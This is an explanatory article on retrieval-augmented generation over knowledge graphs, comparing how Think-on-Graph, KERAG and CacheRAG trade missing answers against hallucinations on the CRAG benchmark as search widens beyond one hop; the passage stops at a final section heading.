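# Searching further in retrieval-augmented language models: fewer missing answers, more hallucination

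## What counts as a missing answer, a hallucination and a hop?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks for material related to a question in an outside source, such as the web or a database, and adds what it finds to a language model's input alongside the question. The model then uses this material to write its answer. A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, so the facts it picks up are no newer than that text and are sparse for obscure subjects. The search can supply facts that the model lacks.

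Lewis and Perez (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined two stores of knowledge, the parameters of a pretrained model and an index of Wikipedia that a neural retriever could search. The combined system wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without the index. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) states that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) helps models answer factual questions beyond their training data but requires extra storage and computation.

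A narrow search often misses the answer, and the model has to reply "I don't know". A wide search finds the answer more often, but it also brings in a lot of other material, some of which leads the model to a wrong answer. Researchers have measured this most directly on knowledge graphs, where search width is counted in whole steps.

### Triples, hops and neighbourhoods

A knowledge graph stores facts about entities such as people, films, companies and places. Each fact is a triple made up of an entity, a named relation, and either a second entity or a value. "Film A – release year – 2011" ends in a value, and "the director – directed – Film A" ends in an entity. The entity at the end of one triple can start another, so the triples form a network. A graph normally also has a schema, which describes the types of entity in it and the relations that can hold between them. A program can work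 out from the schema that it can get from people to films and from films to earnings, without looking up any particular person.

The search starts from the topic entity, the entity named in the question. One hop is one step along a relation, from an entity to another entity or to a value. The neighbourhood is all the triples within a given number of hops, whether or not they are relevant to the question. For a film director, one hop reaches her birthday, her birthplace and the titles of her films. A second hop adds whatever the graph holds about her birthplace and about each of those films, such as cast, budget, running time and earnings. Neighbourhoods can get large. *KERAG* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the main measurements of search width, cites a figure of 2 million triples for a single popular entity.

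### One question, searched twice

An invented example will serve throughout. The question is which of a certain director's films earned the most worldwide. (It is close to the question with which Sun and colleagues illustrate their own system, about the box office of the films of one Patty Ross.) The graph holds these facts:

| Film | Her role | Worldwide earnings | Home earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
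| A | director | 120 million | 30 million |
| B | director | 90 million | 55 million |
| C | director | 60 million | 20 million |
| D | producer only | 200 million | no figure |

The right answer is Film A. A one-hop search returns the four titles and her relation to each, but no earnings. A cautious model replies "I don't know". A model might instead guess, since its training data may have covered the films. KERAG prompts the model to use its own knowledge alongside the retrieved facts, and to answer "I don't know" if it is not confident. A missing answer is therefore likely but not certain.

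A two-hop search returns the earnings, so the model can now identify Film A as the answer. To do so, it has to consider only the films she directed, compare their worldwide earnings, and choose the largest. If it reads the home figures by mistake, it answers B. If it overlooks the difference between directing and producing, it answers D. Both mistakes come from true figures that were not in the model's input after the one-hop search.

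Retrieval noise is retrieved material that does not help to answer the question. The running times and cast lists are noise, and a competent model will mostly ignore them. The home earnings of Film B and the 200 million of Film D are distractors, meaning noise that looks relevant enough to mislead. The summariser is the model that reads the retrieved material and writes the final answer, so it has to tell these apart.

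### The CRAG benchmark

The main experiments on search width use questions from CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote its 4,409 questions with checked answers. The questions cover five domains (finance, sports, music, movies, and an open domain for everything else) and fall into eight types.

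| Type | What the question asks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | a fact unlikely to change, such as a birth date | 27% |
| Simple with condition | a fact under a stated condition, such as a share price on a given date | 16% |
| Set | several items, such as the continents of the southern hemisphere | 9% |
| Comparison | which of two entities comes first, is larger, and so on | 12% |
| Aggregation | a count or total, such as an actor's Oscars | 11% |
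| Multi-hop | a chain of facts, such as the cast of a director's latest film | 9% |
| Post-processing-heavy | further reasoning on the facts, such as a judge's days in office | 4% |
| False premise | something that does not exist, such as a singer's imaginary rap album | 12% |

Of these questions, 2,425 come from web searches and 1,984 from knowledge graphs. For the graph questions, the team wrote more than 600 templates and filled them with nearly equal numbers of entities of high, medium and low popularity. They made multi-hop questions by combining two triples that share an entity. For example, "company 1 – is parent of – company 2" and "company 1 – CEO – person" give a question about who is CEO of company 2's parent company. The first hop towards the answer goes from company 2 back to company 1, against the direction of "is parent of", so a hop can follow a relation in either direction.

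The "multi-hop" label is a poor guide to how many hops a question needs. Sun and colleagues report that 43% of CRAG questions require one hop, 49% two and 8% three, so more than half need a second hop, though only 9% carry the label. This is probably partly because of how the data is laid out. A question about a share price looks simple, but a system may have to look up the company's ticker symbol before it can find the price.

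A system can access CRAG's graphs only through 38 mock APIs, functions that imitate the interfaces of a real data service. One takes a person's name and returns film-related information about them, and another takes a film title and returns information about the film. For the invented question above, a system would call the person function once and then the film function for each title. The graphs hold 2.6 million entities. To make them noisy, Yang and colleagues added random entities of the same type as those the questions need, along with "hard negatives" that have similar names, such as "phantom" for "phantom of the opera". They put the signal-to-noise ratio below 1 to 30.

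Some questions have no answer in the material. The graphs cover only part of the benchmark, and the web pages that come with each question (up to 50) also have gaps. Retrieval recall is the share of questions for which the retrieved material contains the information needed to answer them. Yang and colleagues estimate it at 85% for the full set of web pages, and at 74% for the graph questions alone. They consider the gaps a merit of the design because they make it possible to test whether a system admits that it does not know.

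### Right, missing or wrong

Human graders in CRAG give each answer one of four labels. A perfect answer (1 point) is correct throughout, and an acceptable one (0.5) is useful but has minor errors. A missing answer (0) is "I don't know", an empty reply, or a request to clarify the question. An incorrect answer (−1) gives wrong or irrelevant information.

Automatic grading merges "perfect" and "acceptable" into "accurate", which leaves three outcomes. An answer that matches the reference exactly counts as accurate straight away, and a language model judges the rest. Yang and colleagues averaged over two judge models, in case a model favours its own output, and the judges' labels agreed with human labels 96% and 99% of the time. The three outcomes give three rates, each a share of all questions:

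- accuracy (A), the share answered correctly;
- missing rate (M), the share with a missing answer;
- hallucination rate (H), the share answered wrongly.

Every question falls under exactly one of them, and the truthfulness score (T) is the average number of points per question:

A + M + H = 1

T = A − H

Before CRAG, *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used the same three rates to test what models know without retrieval. Teams in the 2025 round of the competition that grew out of CRAG still used these rates, with T as the ranking score.

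T runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 is ambiguous, because a system can get it by declining every question or by getting half right and half wrong. Substituting A = 1 − M − H gives T = 1 − M − 2H. Compared with a correct answer, a wrong answer therefore lowers T twice as much as a missing one. For example, a system that gets five questions in ten right, leaves three unanswered and gets two wrong has a T of 0.3. A system that gets six right and four wrong has higher accuracy but a lower T, 0.2.

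Most benchmarks score by accuracy alone, which would reverse the ranking of the two. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a large part of why models guess when unsure. If a blank and an error both score zero, guessing can only help. Under T, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and changing the penalty for errors would move that threshold.

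H also depends on how strict the judge is. The grading prompt in KERAG accepts a list only if it contains exactly the same items as the reference, so an answer that gives two of four dividend dates counts as wrong. CRAG's human graders could have rated the same answer acceptable. KERAG's tables therefore count some incomplete answers as hallucinations.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

H counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. Many researchers use "hallucination" more narrowly. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, where the output departs from real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, where it contradicts, ignores or adds to the text in the model's input. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) considers only faithfulness hallucination. Its method splits an answer into claims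 and checks each against the retrieved text, without using outside knowledge.

The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that has read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open-domain questions would call it true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state what it checks claims against, and which source takes priority when two conflict. For H, claims are checked only against the benchmark's list of correct answers, even when the retrieved material conflicts with it.

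Suppose, in the film example, that the model replies "Film B, which took 55 million at home". The graph supports that claim, so a check for unsupported text would not flag it, but CRAG's grading still counts it under H because it doesn't answer the question asked. A faithful copy of a wrong fact also counts under H. If a typing error in the graph gave Film C 600 million, a model that answered "Film C" would match its source but be wrong. Conversely, a model that has only the four titles and answers "Film A" from memory is accurate by CRAG's standard but unsupported by the narrower one. The two senses overlap a good deal. For example, a reply that Film B earned the most worldwide, written with all the figures in the input, is both false and unfaithful.

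Even people who use these scores mix up the meanings of "hallucination". *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the 2025 competition, defines hallucination as wrong or irrelevant information that the image or the retrieved knowledge doesn't support, but then counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination. From here on, "hallucination" has the broad meaning used in H, which is any incorrect answer. A rise in H after a wider search therefore doesn't prove that the model has begun to make more things up, because it may be copying accurately from the wrong triple.

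When a system searches further, some questions that it had answered with "I don't know" get a right answer, and others get a wrong one because the model now has figures to compare and picks the wrong one. A few questions that it had answered correctly with the narrow search may also go wrong if the extra material interferes. So M tends to fall while A and H both rise, and T improves only if A gains more than H does. The size of each change has to be measured, and it may differ between graphs, question sets and summarisers.

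## Why does a narrow search miss answers, and how do systems search further?

The simplest reason a search misses an answer is that the answer is too many hops away, as with the earnings in the film example. Raising the fixed number of hops doesn't fully solve the problem. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) points out that a fixed number can exclude correct answers when it is too small and adds substantial noise when it is too large.

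### Queries for relations that do not exist

Researchers were building systems to answer questions from knowledge graphs long before language models could read large amounts of retrieved material. Most of these systems used semantic parsing, in which a program translates the question into a formal query, often in SPARQL, the standard query language for graph data. The database then returns whatever matches the query exactly. When the translation is right, the answer is precise, with almost no noise.

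When a parser translates a question into a slightly wrong query, the database often returns nothing. In KERAG, Sun and colleagues give the example "Which books by J. K. Rowling are related to magic?" The parser might search for books with Rowling as author and "magic" as topic. But the graph's book entries may have no "topic" relation, and the word "magic" may appear only in a book's description. The answer would be clear from reading the entries, so one remedy is to fetch them whole and have a language model read them.

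Semantic parsing does well on simple questions. Sun and colleagues tested a parser called WikiSP on the Head-to-Tail questions (which they call Head2Tail), paired with DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. WikiSP left only 7.6% of these questions unanswered. GPT-4o may partly explain this result, since it wrote the final answers and could draw on its own knowledge.

### Detours around a missing link

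Sometimes the graph lacks the triple that states the answer but holds others that imply it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, give the example of Justin Bieber's brother. A complete graph links Justin to Jaxon Bieber by the relation "has brother". If that triple is missing, a system can still go from Justin to his father Jeremy by "has parent", and from Jeremy to Jaxon by "has child". A one-hop search cannot find this two-hop path. The path is also less precise than the direct link, because Jeremy's children include Justin himself and "has child" covers daughters as well as sons, so the summariser has to rule some people out.

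An earlier experiment measured how much systems depend on particular links. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used WebQSP, a common set of questions about the Freebase graph. For each question, they found a shortest path from the topic entity to the answer and deleted one triple from it. They measured accuracy as the share of a question's reference answers that appear in the output, averaged over questions. The accuracy of RoG, a system trained to plan paths through the graph, fell from 76.75% to 65.43%. Deleting 20% of all triples at random lowered it only to 72.15%.

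A missing link can lead a system to give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". One question asked which country Justin Bieber was born in. The triple giving his nationality as Canadian had been deleted, but the graph still recorded that he was born in London and that this London is in Canada. RoG answered "London", and another system, G-Retriever, answered "Ontario". CRAG's grading would count both as hallucinations, so a search that stops short can raise H as well as M.

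Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts deleted in this experiment may have been impossible for any system to infer from what was left. The 2026 study addresses this weakness with a benchmark called BRINK. A rule-mining program searches a graph for rules such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings". The team then deletes only triples that one of these rules can recover from the remaining graph, and GPT-4 writes a question about each deleted triple. They built question sets on three graphs, the smallest a synthetic family tree with about 17,600 triples and the largest a section of Wikidata with over 20 million. They also replaced entity names with random numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

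Zhou and colleagues tested six systems. For questions where a system gave at least one correct answer, they measured how often its reply included the answer behind the deleted link. This share fell for every system on every graph, but it fell less for systems trained on incomplete graphs than for those that rely on prompting alone.

In about 70% of the failures, the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer. One question was about the source of New York City's mortgage estimates. The graph still connected the city to Manhattan, and Manhattan to the US housing department, but the system retrieved a path through a telephone number to Pace University and gave the university as its answer.

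When the researchers gave GPT-4o both the detour and the rule, it answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly, depending on the graph. Finding the detour therefore seems harder than using it. But this test was easier than normal use, where a model would have to work out the rule itself and decide whether to trust it. Some of the rules are weak, since the minimum confidence was 0.3, meaning that the graph contained the conclusion in as few as 30% of the cases where the premises held.

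### Models that write their own queries

A language model with access to the graph can write its own calls instead of relying on a separate parser. Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on CRAG's graph questions and compared the results with those of the same models answering from memory.

| Model | Graph access | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
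| GPT-4o | none | 34.1% | 9.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | writes its own calls | 36.2% | 4.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 30.6% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | writes its own calls | 22.0% | 5.7% | 72.3% |

Both models left more questions unanswered with access to the graph than without it, and Llama also got fewer right. Sun and colleagues attribute the high missing rates to planning errors. If the model picks the wrong function or chains two functions badly, the search returns too little, and later steps cannot make up for it. An empty result may also make a model less likely to answer from memory, which would explain why hallucinations fell too.

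On Head2Tail, where most questions need a single fact, the same approach worked much better. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 79.9%. It left 16.6% of questions unanswered, compared with 21.7% for Llama. The difficulty on CRAG therefore probably lies more in chaining queries together than in writing each one.

In *CacheRAG*, Sun and Chen (2026) ran a similar test on CRAG with StructGPT, a framework through which models call data interfaces. The missing rate was 62.3% with Llama, 54.2% with GPT-4o and 44.5% with a DeepSeek model. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and models have since become far better at using tools, so the figures are more useful for showing how this approach fails than for predicting how often it would fail now.

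### Path search: Think-on-Graph

Three designs for searching further differ mainly in how much they keep at each hop. Think-on-Graph (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the KERAG team) is the most selective. It uses beam search, which extends several candidate paths at once and keeps only the best few after each step.

In the team's example, the question is which party has the majority in the country that Canberra belongs to. A language model first identifies Canberra as the topic entity. Two ready-made database queries list every relation that leads into or out of Canberra, and the model scores these and keeps the best three: "capital of", "country" and "territory". The system then looks up the entities that these relations connect to Canberra, which are Australia (twice) and the Australian Capital Territory. If there are more entities than the system can keep, the model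 scores them too and drops the weakest.

The model now checks whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. None of them involves a party, so the search continues from the entities it has kept. The next hop finds that Australia's prime minister is Anthony Albanese. The graph has no "majority party" relation, so a formal query for one would have returned nothing, but the model can supply Albanese's party from its training and answer the question.

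By default, Think-on-Graph keeps three paths and goes at most three hops. If the model still rates the evidence as insufficient, it answers using only what it learned in training, so some questions that might have gone unanswered get a guess instead. In the paper's tests, accuracy improved as the number of paths and the number of hops rose from one to four. The gains from extra hops shrank after three, because few questions need more than that.

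Keeping only three paths is a problem when the answer depends on comparing many entities. In the film example there are four titles, so the model has to drop one before it has seen any earnings. Dropping Film D would do no harm, since the director only produced it, but the titles don't show which film earned the most, so the model could just as easily drop Film A. For a director with twelve films, it would have to drop nine. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024) uses text about the entities when choosing which to keep, which would help if a film's page mentioned its earnings.

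Following only a few paths also makes a system more sensitive to gaps in the graph. When Zhou and colleagues deleted one triple per question from a shortest path in their 2025 experiment, Think-on-Graph's accuracy on WebQSP fell from 44.19% to 38.25%. Accuracy without retrieval was 34.63%, so the deletion removed more than half of the gain from using the graph.

### Neighbourhood search: KERAG

KERAG collects everything around the topic entity that could be relevant, instead of choosing paths, and leaves the summariser to find the answer. Before retrieving anything, it draws up a plan with four parts: the domain of the question, the topic entity, the relations to filter out, and the number of hops. For the film question, the planning goes as follows.

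1. A language model reads the question and identifies the topic entity (the director) and the domain (movies).
2. The system consults the schema to see which relations a person can have and what is at the other end of each.
3. The model marks the relations that cannot matter, such as birthday and birthplace, and judges whether the rest would be enough to answer the question. The titles of films without their earnings are not enough.
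4. If the model judges that there is enough, planning ends and the plan records the number of hops. Otherwise the system returns to step 2 for the next hop, unless no relevant relation is left or it has reached the hop limit.

On the second pass, the system looks at the schema for films, finds a relation for earnings, and stops with a two-hop plan. It then turns the plan into calls, one for the director and one for each title. The summariser receives the earnings of all four films, so Film A cannot drop out early as it could in a beam search. It also receives the home earnings and the data for Film D, because KERAG removes only relations that are clearly irrelevant to the question. Sun and colleagues give the example of removing Oscar awards when the question is about box office.

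Planning with the schema saves a lot of work because the model selects earnings as relevant once for all the films, whereas Think-on-Graph chooses separately for each entity. But the schema shows only which relations can exist. It doesn't show that the graph lacks a home figure for Film D, and if the worldwide figure for Film A were also missing, KERAG would still limit its search to two hops.

On Head2Tail, the team used a stopping test that avoids this problem. The model sees the triples retrieved so far and replies that they are sufficient, that it needs more, or that the search started from the wrong entity. In both versions, a prompted model makes this decision without being trained for the task.

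### Bounded expansion: CacheRAG

Sun and Chen, who had both worked on KERAG, built CacheRAG, which starts with a targeted query and widens the search only if the result looks incomplete. To improve the first attempt, it stores plans that worked for earlier questions and shows the model five of them. It also looks up which relations the topic entity has, so the model can match "magic" to a relation such as "genre" instead of inventing one called "topic".

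The example in the paper asks which other films by the director of *Inception* received a Best Picture nomination in 2018. A first attempt without stored plans looks for a 2018 nomination of *Inception* itself and finds nothing. With examples of similar questions, the model first looks for the film's director, Christopher Nolan. A language model then checks whether the retrieved triples are complete. As they aren't, the system applies two operators:

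- Depth expansion follows one chosen relation a hop further. Here it goes from Nolan to the films he directed, including *Interstellar* and *Dunkirk*.
- Breadth expansion takes in the one-hop neighbourhood of the entities it has reached. Around *Dunkirk*, it finds the 2018 nomination.

CacheRAG repeats the check after each round and stops when the model rates the evidence as complete or the plan reaches three hops. In breadth expansion, it ranks an entity's relations by similarity to the question and keeps the top 30. If the evidence is still incomplete when the search ends, CacheRAG answers from the model's own knowledge, as Think-on-Graph does.

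### How quickly the material grows

Suppose that every entity has 30 triples, each leading to a different new entity. One hop returns 30 triples. A second hop adds 30 for each of the 30 entities, and a third adds 30 for each of the 900 entities after that. With *b* triples per entity and *h* hops, the total is

b + b² + … + bʰ

For b = 30, that makes 930 triples at two hops and 27,930 at three. A search of a real graph may reach fewer, because many triples end in a value with no further links and because neighbourhoods overlap. It may also reach more, because a well-connected entity such as a country can have far more than 30 links.

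The same steep growth occurs in real graphs. *SeedER* (2026) counted the nodes within reach of a few starting points on three graphs, two of which had over a million nodes. The count grew by orders of magnitude with each increase in range and approached a large fraction of the graph within a few hops. On average, two hops reached a very large part of the STaRK-MAG graph.

For this reason, systems that search several hops usually limit what they carry forward. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) scores the triples at every hop and discards those below a threshold. *HiddenPathQA* (2026), a benchmark whose search areas extend up to six hops, keeps at most ten outgoing links from the topic entity and fewer from entities further out. Keeping ten links at every hop would have allowed up to 1,111,110 triples per question.

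CacheRAG's limits appear to have a much larger effect than this. Sun and Chen calculate that the memory needed for breadth expansion grows with the number of hops times the number of relations, which is at most 3 × 30 = 90. But this holds only if the system expands about one entity per hop. The table compares that case with full expansion, assuming that each relation has a single triple.

| Hops | Every entity expanded | One entity expanded per hop |
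|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 930 | 60 |
| 3 | 27,930 | 90 |

The hop limit does not seem to cap the number of entities awaiting expansion, though Sun and Chen's analysis treats it as if it did. In their own example, a single step from Nolan leads to his whole filmography. For a director with twelve films, breadth expansion would keep up to 30 relations for each film, or 360 in all. The cap also applies to relations, not triples, and a film's "cast" relation alone might have 50 triples.

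The hop limit still stops the search from going on indefinitely, and following one relation at a time leaves most branches unexplored. But neither cap directly limits how many entities the system expands. If it expanded all of them and kept 30 relations for each, it could end up with 27,930 triples.

### What the wider search finds

Both neighbourhood search and bounded expansion raise retrieval recall. On Head2Tail, which has 1,125 test questions, KERAG's recall was 0.952 against 0.844 for Think-on-Graph, a difference of about 120 questions. On CRAG, KERAG's recall was 0.967.

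For Head2Tail, Sun and colleagues count a retrieval as successful if it contains the answer entity. This suits simple questions, where the answer is normally at the end of the relevant triple. It would be misleading for the film question, because a one-hop search returns the title "Film A" without the earnings that make it the answer. High recall is also easy to reach, since a search that returned the whole graph would score nearly 1. The figures show that wider search finds what it should, but they don't measure how it affects the answers.

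CacheRAG's expansion raised recall on CRAG from 0.756 to 0.927. Sun and Chen attribute the gain to both operators in one place and to breadth expansion alone in another. The second explanation fits their other results better. Without breadth expansion, CacheRAG left 25.4% of questions unanswered, close to the 24.4% for which a search with a recall of 0.756 misses the information. KERAG had higher recall on CRAG, as expected from a search with fewer limits, but the two systems used different planning models, so the gap may have other causes.

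### Model calls and waiting time

Wider retrieval doesn't necessarily need more calls to a language model. For D hops, KERAG makes one call to identify the topic entity, one per hop to filter relations and decide whether to stop, and one to write the answer, for a total of D + 2. Sun and colleagues put Think-on-Graph's total at ND + D + 2 for N paths, because it also has to evaluate each path. The Think-on-Graph team gives a higher worst-case total of 2ND + D + 1, with up to N calls per hop to choose relations, up to N per hop to choose entities, one per hop to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and one at the end to write the answer.

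| System | Model calls | At three hops and three paths |
|---|---|---|
| KERAG | D + 2 | 5 |
| CacheRAG | D + 3 | 6 |
| Think-on-Graph, as counted by Sun and colleagues | ND + D + 2 | 14 |
| Think-on-Graph, as counted by its own team | 2ND + D + 1 | 22 |
| Think-on-Graph, choosing entities at random | ND + D + 1 | 13 |
| Think-on-Graph, choosing by text similarity | D + 1 | 4 |

The version of Think-on-Graph that uses the least computation replaces the model's choices with simple measures of how closely a relation or entity matches the wording of the question. This lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 15.1 on another. KERAG keeps the model's choices but saves computation by having the model make them for whole types of entity at once.

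The systems differ less in time than in number of calls. On Head2Tail, KERAG took 3.18 seconds per question on average, StructGPT 4.46 and Think-on-Graph 4.96. Most of these questions need only one fact, so Think-on-Graph would rarely have come near its maximum number of calls. The choice of model also affects the comparison, since KERAG ran on a small model, Llama-3-8B, while StructGPT used GPT-4o.

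KERAG and CacheRAG, which search more widely, were both slower on CRAG than their strongest competitor, apex. Apex won a prize in the 2024 CRAG competition and uses hand-written rules to choose its calls. KERAG took 8.55 seconds and apex took 6.96. In Sun and Chen's tests, CacheRAG took 9.44 seconds and apex took 5.96. Depth and breadth expansion took 3.93 seconds of CacheRAG's time, more than any other stage and slightly more than the 3.48-second gap with apex.

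## How much does searching beyond one hop change the results?

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of searching beyond one hop by running KERAG at different search widths on the same 578 graph questions from CRAG. The narrowest version could retrieve only the one-hop neighbourhood of the topic entity. The widest used exhaustive retrieval, which CRAG's functions limit to three hops. The rest of the system, including the kind of filter and summariser, stayed the same.

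Llama-3.1-70B planned the searches, and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the answers after extra training on CRAG questions from a separate set of 604. Llama-3.1-70B also graded the answers as correct, missing or incorrect. Its grading was 98.4% reliable overall, with 98.2% on correct answers, 96.8% on incorrect ones and 100% on missing ones. Errors this rare probably affect both versions about equally, so they can't explain much of the difference between them.

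Sun and Chen count 296 questions of the simple type among the 578, or 51%, compared with 27% across the whole CRAG benchmark. Only 23 are labeled multi-hop. But if the test set has the same mix of hops as the full benchmark, 57% of its questions, or about 330, need facts that a one-hop search cannot reach.

### From one hop to exhaustive retrieval

The table gives KERAG's results, with the number of questions worked out from the published rates.

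| | One hop | Exhaustive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | 58.7% (339) | 73.2% (423) | +14.5 points (+84) |
| Missing rate (M) | 30.1% (174) | 6.6% (38) | −23.5 points (−136) |
| Hallucination rate (H) | 11.2% (65) | 20.2% (117) | +9.0 points (+52) |
| Truthfulness score (T) | 0.474 | 0.529 | +0.055 |

The one-hop version got 339 questions right, though only about 250 should need a single hop. The other 90 or so correct answers probably came from what the model already knew, or from guesses on questions with only two possible answers, such as which of two companies is larger.

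Sun and colleagues also tested a version limited to two hops. H rose by 9 points between one hop and two, the same as between one hop and exhaustive retrieval, so the third hop added almost no wrong answers on balance. This isn't very surprising, because only about 46 of the questions should need a third hop, and KERAG stops expanding once its planner classifies the retrieved information as sufficient, so most searches end before the third hop. A third hop could add many more wrong answers if a system took it for every question.

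The text of the KERAG paper misreports the results in its table in two places. It states that multi-hop retrieval "increased missing rate by 25%", when M fell by 23.5 points. It also swaps the results of two ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). Removing multi-hop retrieval actually lowered T by 10.4% relative to the full system, and removing the filter lowered it by 7.4%.

### Where the missing answers went

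Searching beyond one hop reduced KERAG's missing answers by a net 136. Right answers rose by 84 and wrong answers by 52, so about 62% of the net gain in answers was right. When the one-hop version gave an answer, it was right 84% of the time (339 out of 404), so the answers KERAG gained by searching further were much less reliable than the ones it could already give.

These are net figures, so they don't show how the answer to each question changed. The simplest possibility is that 84 questions went from missing to right, 52 went from missing to wrong, and the rest stayed the same. Another is that some questions the one-hop version got right went wrong after the search retrieved more material. In the film example, a model given only the four titles might correctly answer Film A from its training, but switch to Film D when it is also given that film's figure of 200 million. The table below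 shows two invented sets of changes that would both produce KERAG's totals.

| Change in the answer | No right answers lost | Twenty right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing to right | 84 | 104 |
| Missing to wrong | 52 | 32 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 20 |
| **Net change in right answers** | **+84** | **+84** |
| **Net change in wrong answers** | **+52** | **+52** |

The number of right answers lost affects how the damage could be reduced. If none were lost, wider search only did harm on questions the system would otherwise have declined. If twenty were lost, it also did harm on questions the system had already answered correctly, which a system could avoid by not searching further when it has what it needs. Sun and colleagues publish only the totals, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

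The sample is large enough to show that both A and H rose. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 20 points for the rise in A and 5 to 13 points for the rise in H.

The gain in T is less certain. The same method gives a margin of about ±0.09, which is larger than the gain of 0.055. This may overstate the uncertainty, because it treats the two runs as independent even though they used the same questions. If no answers switched between right and wrong, the margin would shrink to about ±0.04 and the gain would be fairly clear. Each switch would widen the margin, so confidence that T improved also depends on these hidden changes.

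### Popular and obscure entities

Sun and colleagues split the results by how popular the topic entity is. Each cell gives the figure for one-hop retrieval, then the figure for exhaustive retrieval.

| Topic entity | Questions | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 187 | 62.6% → 75.4% | 22.5% → 2.7% | 15.0% → 21.9% | 0.476 → 0.535 |
| Middling | 203 | 59.6% → 73.4% | 31.0% → 5.9% | 9.4% → 20.7% | 0.502 → 0.527 |
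| Obscure | 188 | 53.7% → 70.7% | 36.7% → 11.2% | 9.6% → 18.1% | 0.441 → 0.527 |

In all three groups, A and H rose, M fell a long way, and T improved a little. Accuracy rose most for obscure entities, by 17 points, compared with about 13 for popular ones. This makes sense because a model is less likely to know about an obscure entity from training, so it depends more on what the search finds.

H rose least for popular entities, even though they have the most triples around them and so the most potential distractors. It rose by 7 points for them, compared with 11 for middling entities and 8.5 for obscure ones. I wouldn't conclude much from this.

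Each group has only about 200 questions, so the margin of error on each of these rises is 7 or 8 points, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### A much smaller cost in CacheRAG

Sun and Chen ran a similar experiment with CacheRAG, using the same 578 questions and grading model. They compared the full system with one version without breadth expansion and another without depth expansion.

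| Version | Accuracy | Missing rate | Hallucination rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without depth expansion | 58.3% | 32.5% | 9.2% | 0.491 |
| Without breadth expansion | 63.8% | 25.4% | 10.8% | 0.530 |
| Full system | 82.4% | 6.4% | 11.2% | 0.711 |

CacheRAG without depth expansion scored almost the same as KERAG's one-hop search. Adding depth expansion raised A by 24.1 points and lowered M by 26.1, while H rose by only 2.0. That is about 139 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. CacheRAG therefore gained more than eleven right answers for each extra wrong one, compared with fewer than two for KERAG. Adding breadth expansion to a system that already had depth expansion raised A by 18.6 points and H by only 0.4, which is two or three more wrong answers.

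Depth expansion may not account for the whole 24.1 points. Sun and Chen describe the version without it as a single round of retrieval from the initial plan. Breadth expansion happens in later rounds, so this version probably had neither kind of expansion. If so, depth expansion alone raised A from 58.3% to 63.8% and H from 9.2% to 10.8%, and breadth expansion accounted for the rest of the change. The effect of searching further is the same either way, but most of the benefit would come from breadth expansion, which searches all around the entities already reached and is the part closest to KERAG's method.

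The margin of error on CacheRAG's rise in H is about ±3.5 points, so the true rise could be zero, or it could be more than 5 points. The 7-point gap between the two systems' rises is still slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but several differences between the systems could explain it.

| | KERAG | CacheRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-70B plans, and a specially trained Llama-3.1-8B answers | DeepSeek-V3, with no extra training |
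| Narrow search | The one-hop neighbourhood | One planned retrieval, not strictly limited to one hop |
| Help with planning | A few fixed examples | Stored plans from similar questions |
| Reason to search further | The schema suggests that the relations so far are not enough | The triples retrieved so far look incomplete |
| Relations kept | All except the clearly irrelevant | The 30 closest to the question, in breadth expansion |
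| Evidence still incomplete at the end | The summariser answers or declines | The model answers from its own knowledge |

The choice of model probably matters a lot. When Sun and colleagues ran KERAG with DeepSeek-V3, H under exhaustive retrieval was 10.9%, close to CacheRAG's 11.2%. But they don't report a one-hop result for that model, so we can't tell how much of the 10.9% came from searching further.

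The results may also depend on why a system expands its search. If CacheRAG's first retrieval already contains the director's films and their earnings, the search can end there, and no extra facts are added that could lead the model to a wrong answer. KERAG has less information when deciding whether to expand, because the schema doesn't show which facts a search will return.

No experiment has changed these features one at a time while also varying the search width, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains. The comparison does show that wider search doesn't have to raise H by 9 points, as it did for KERAG, because another system gained more right answers on the same questions with a much smaller rise in H.

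### Two hops against three

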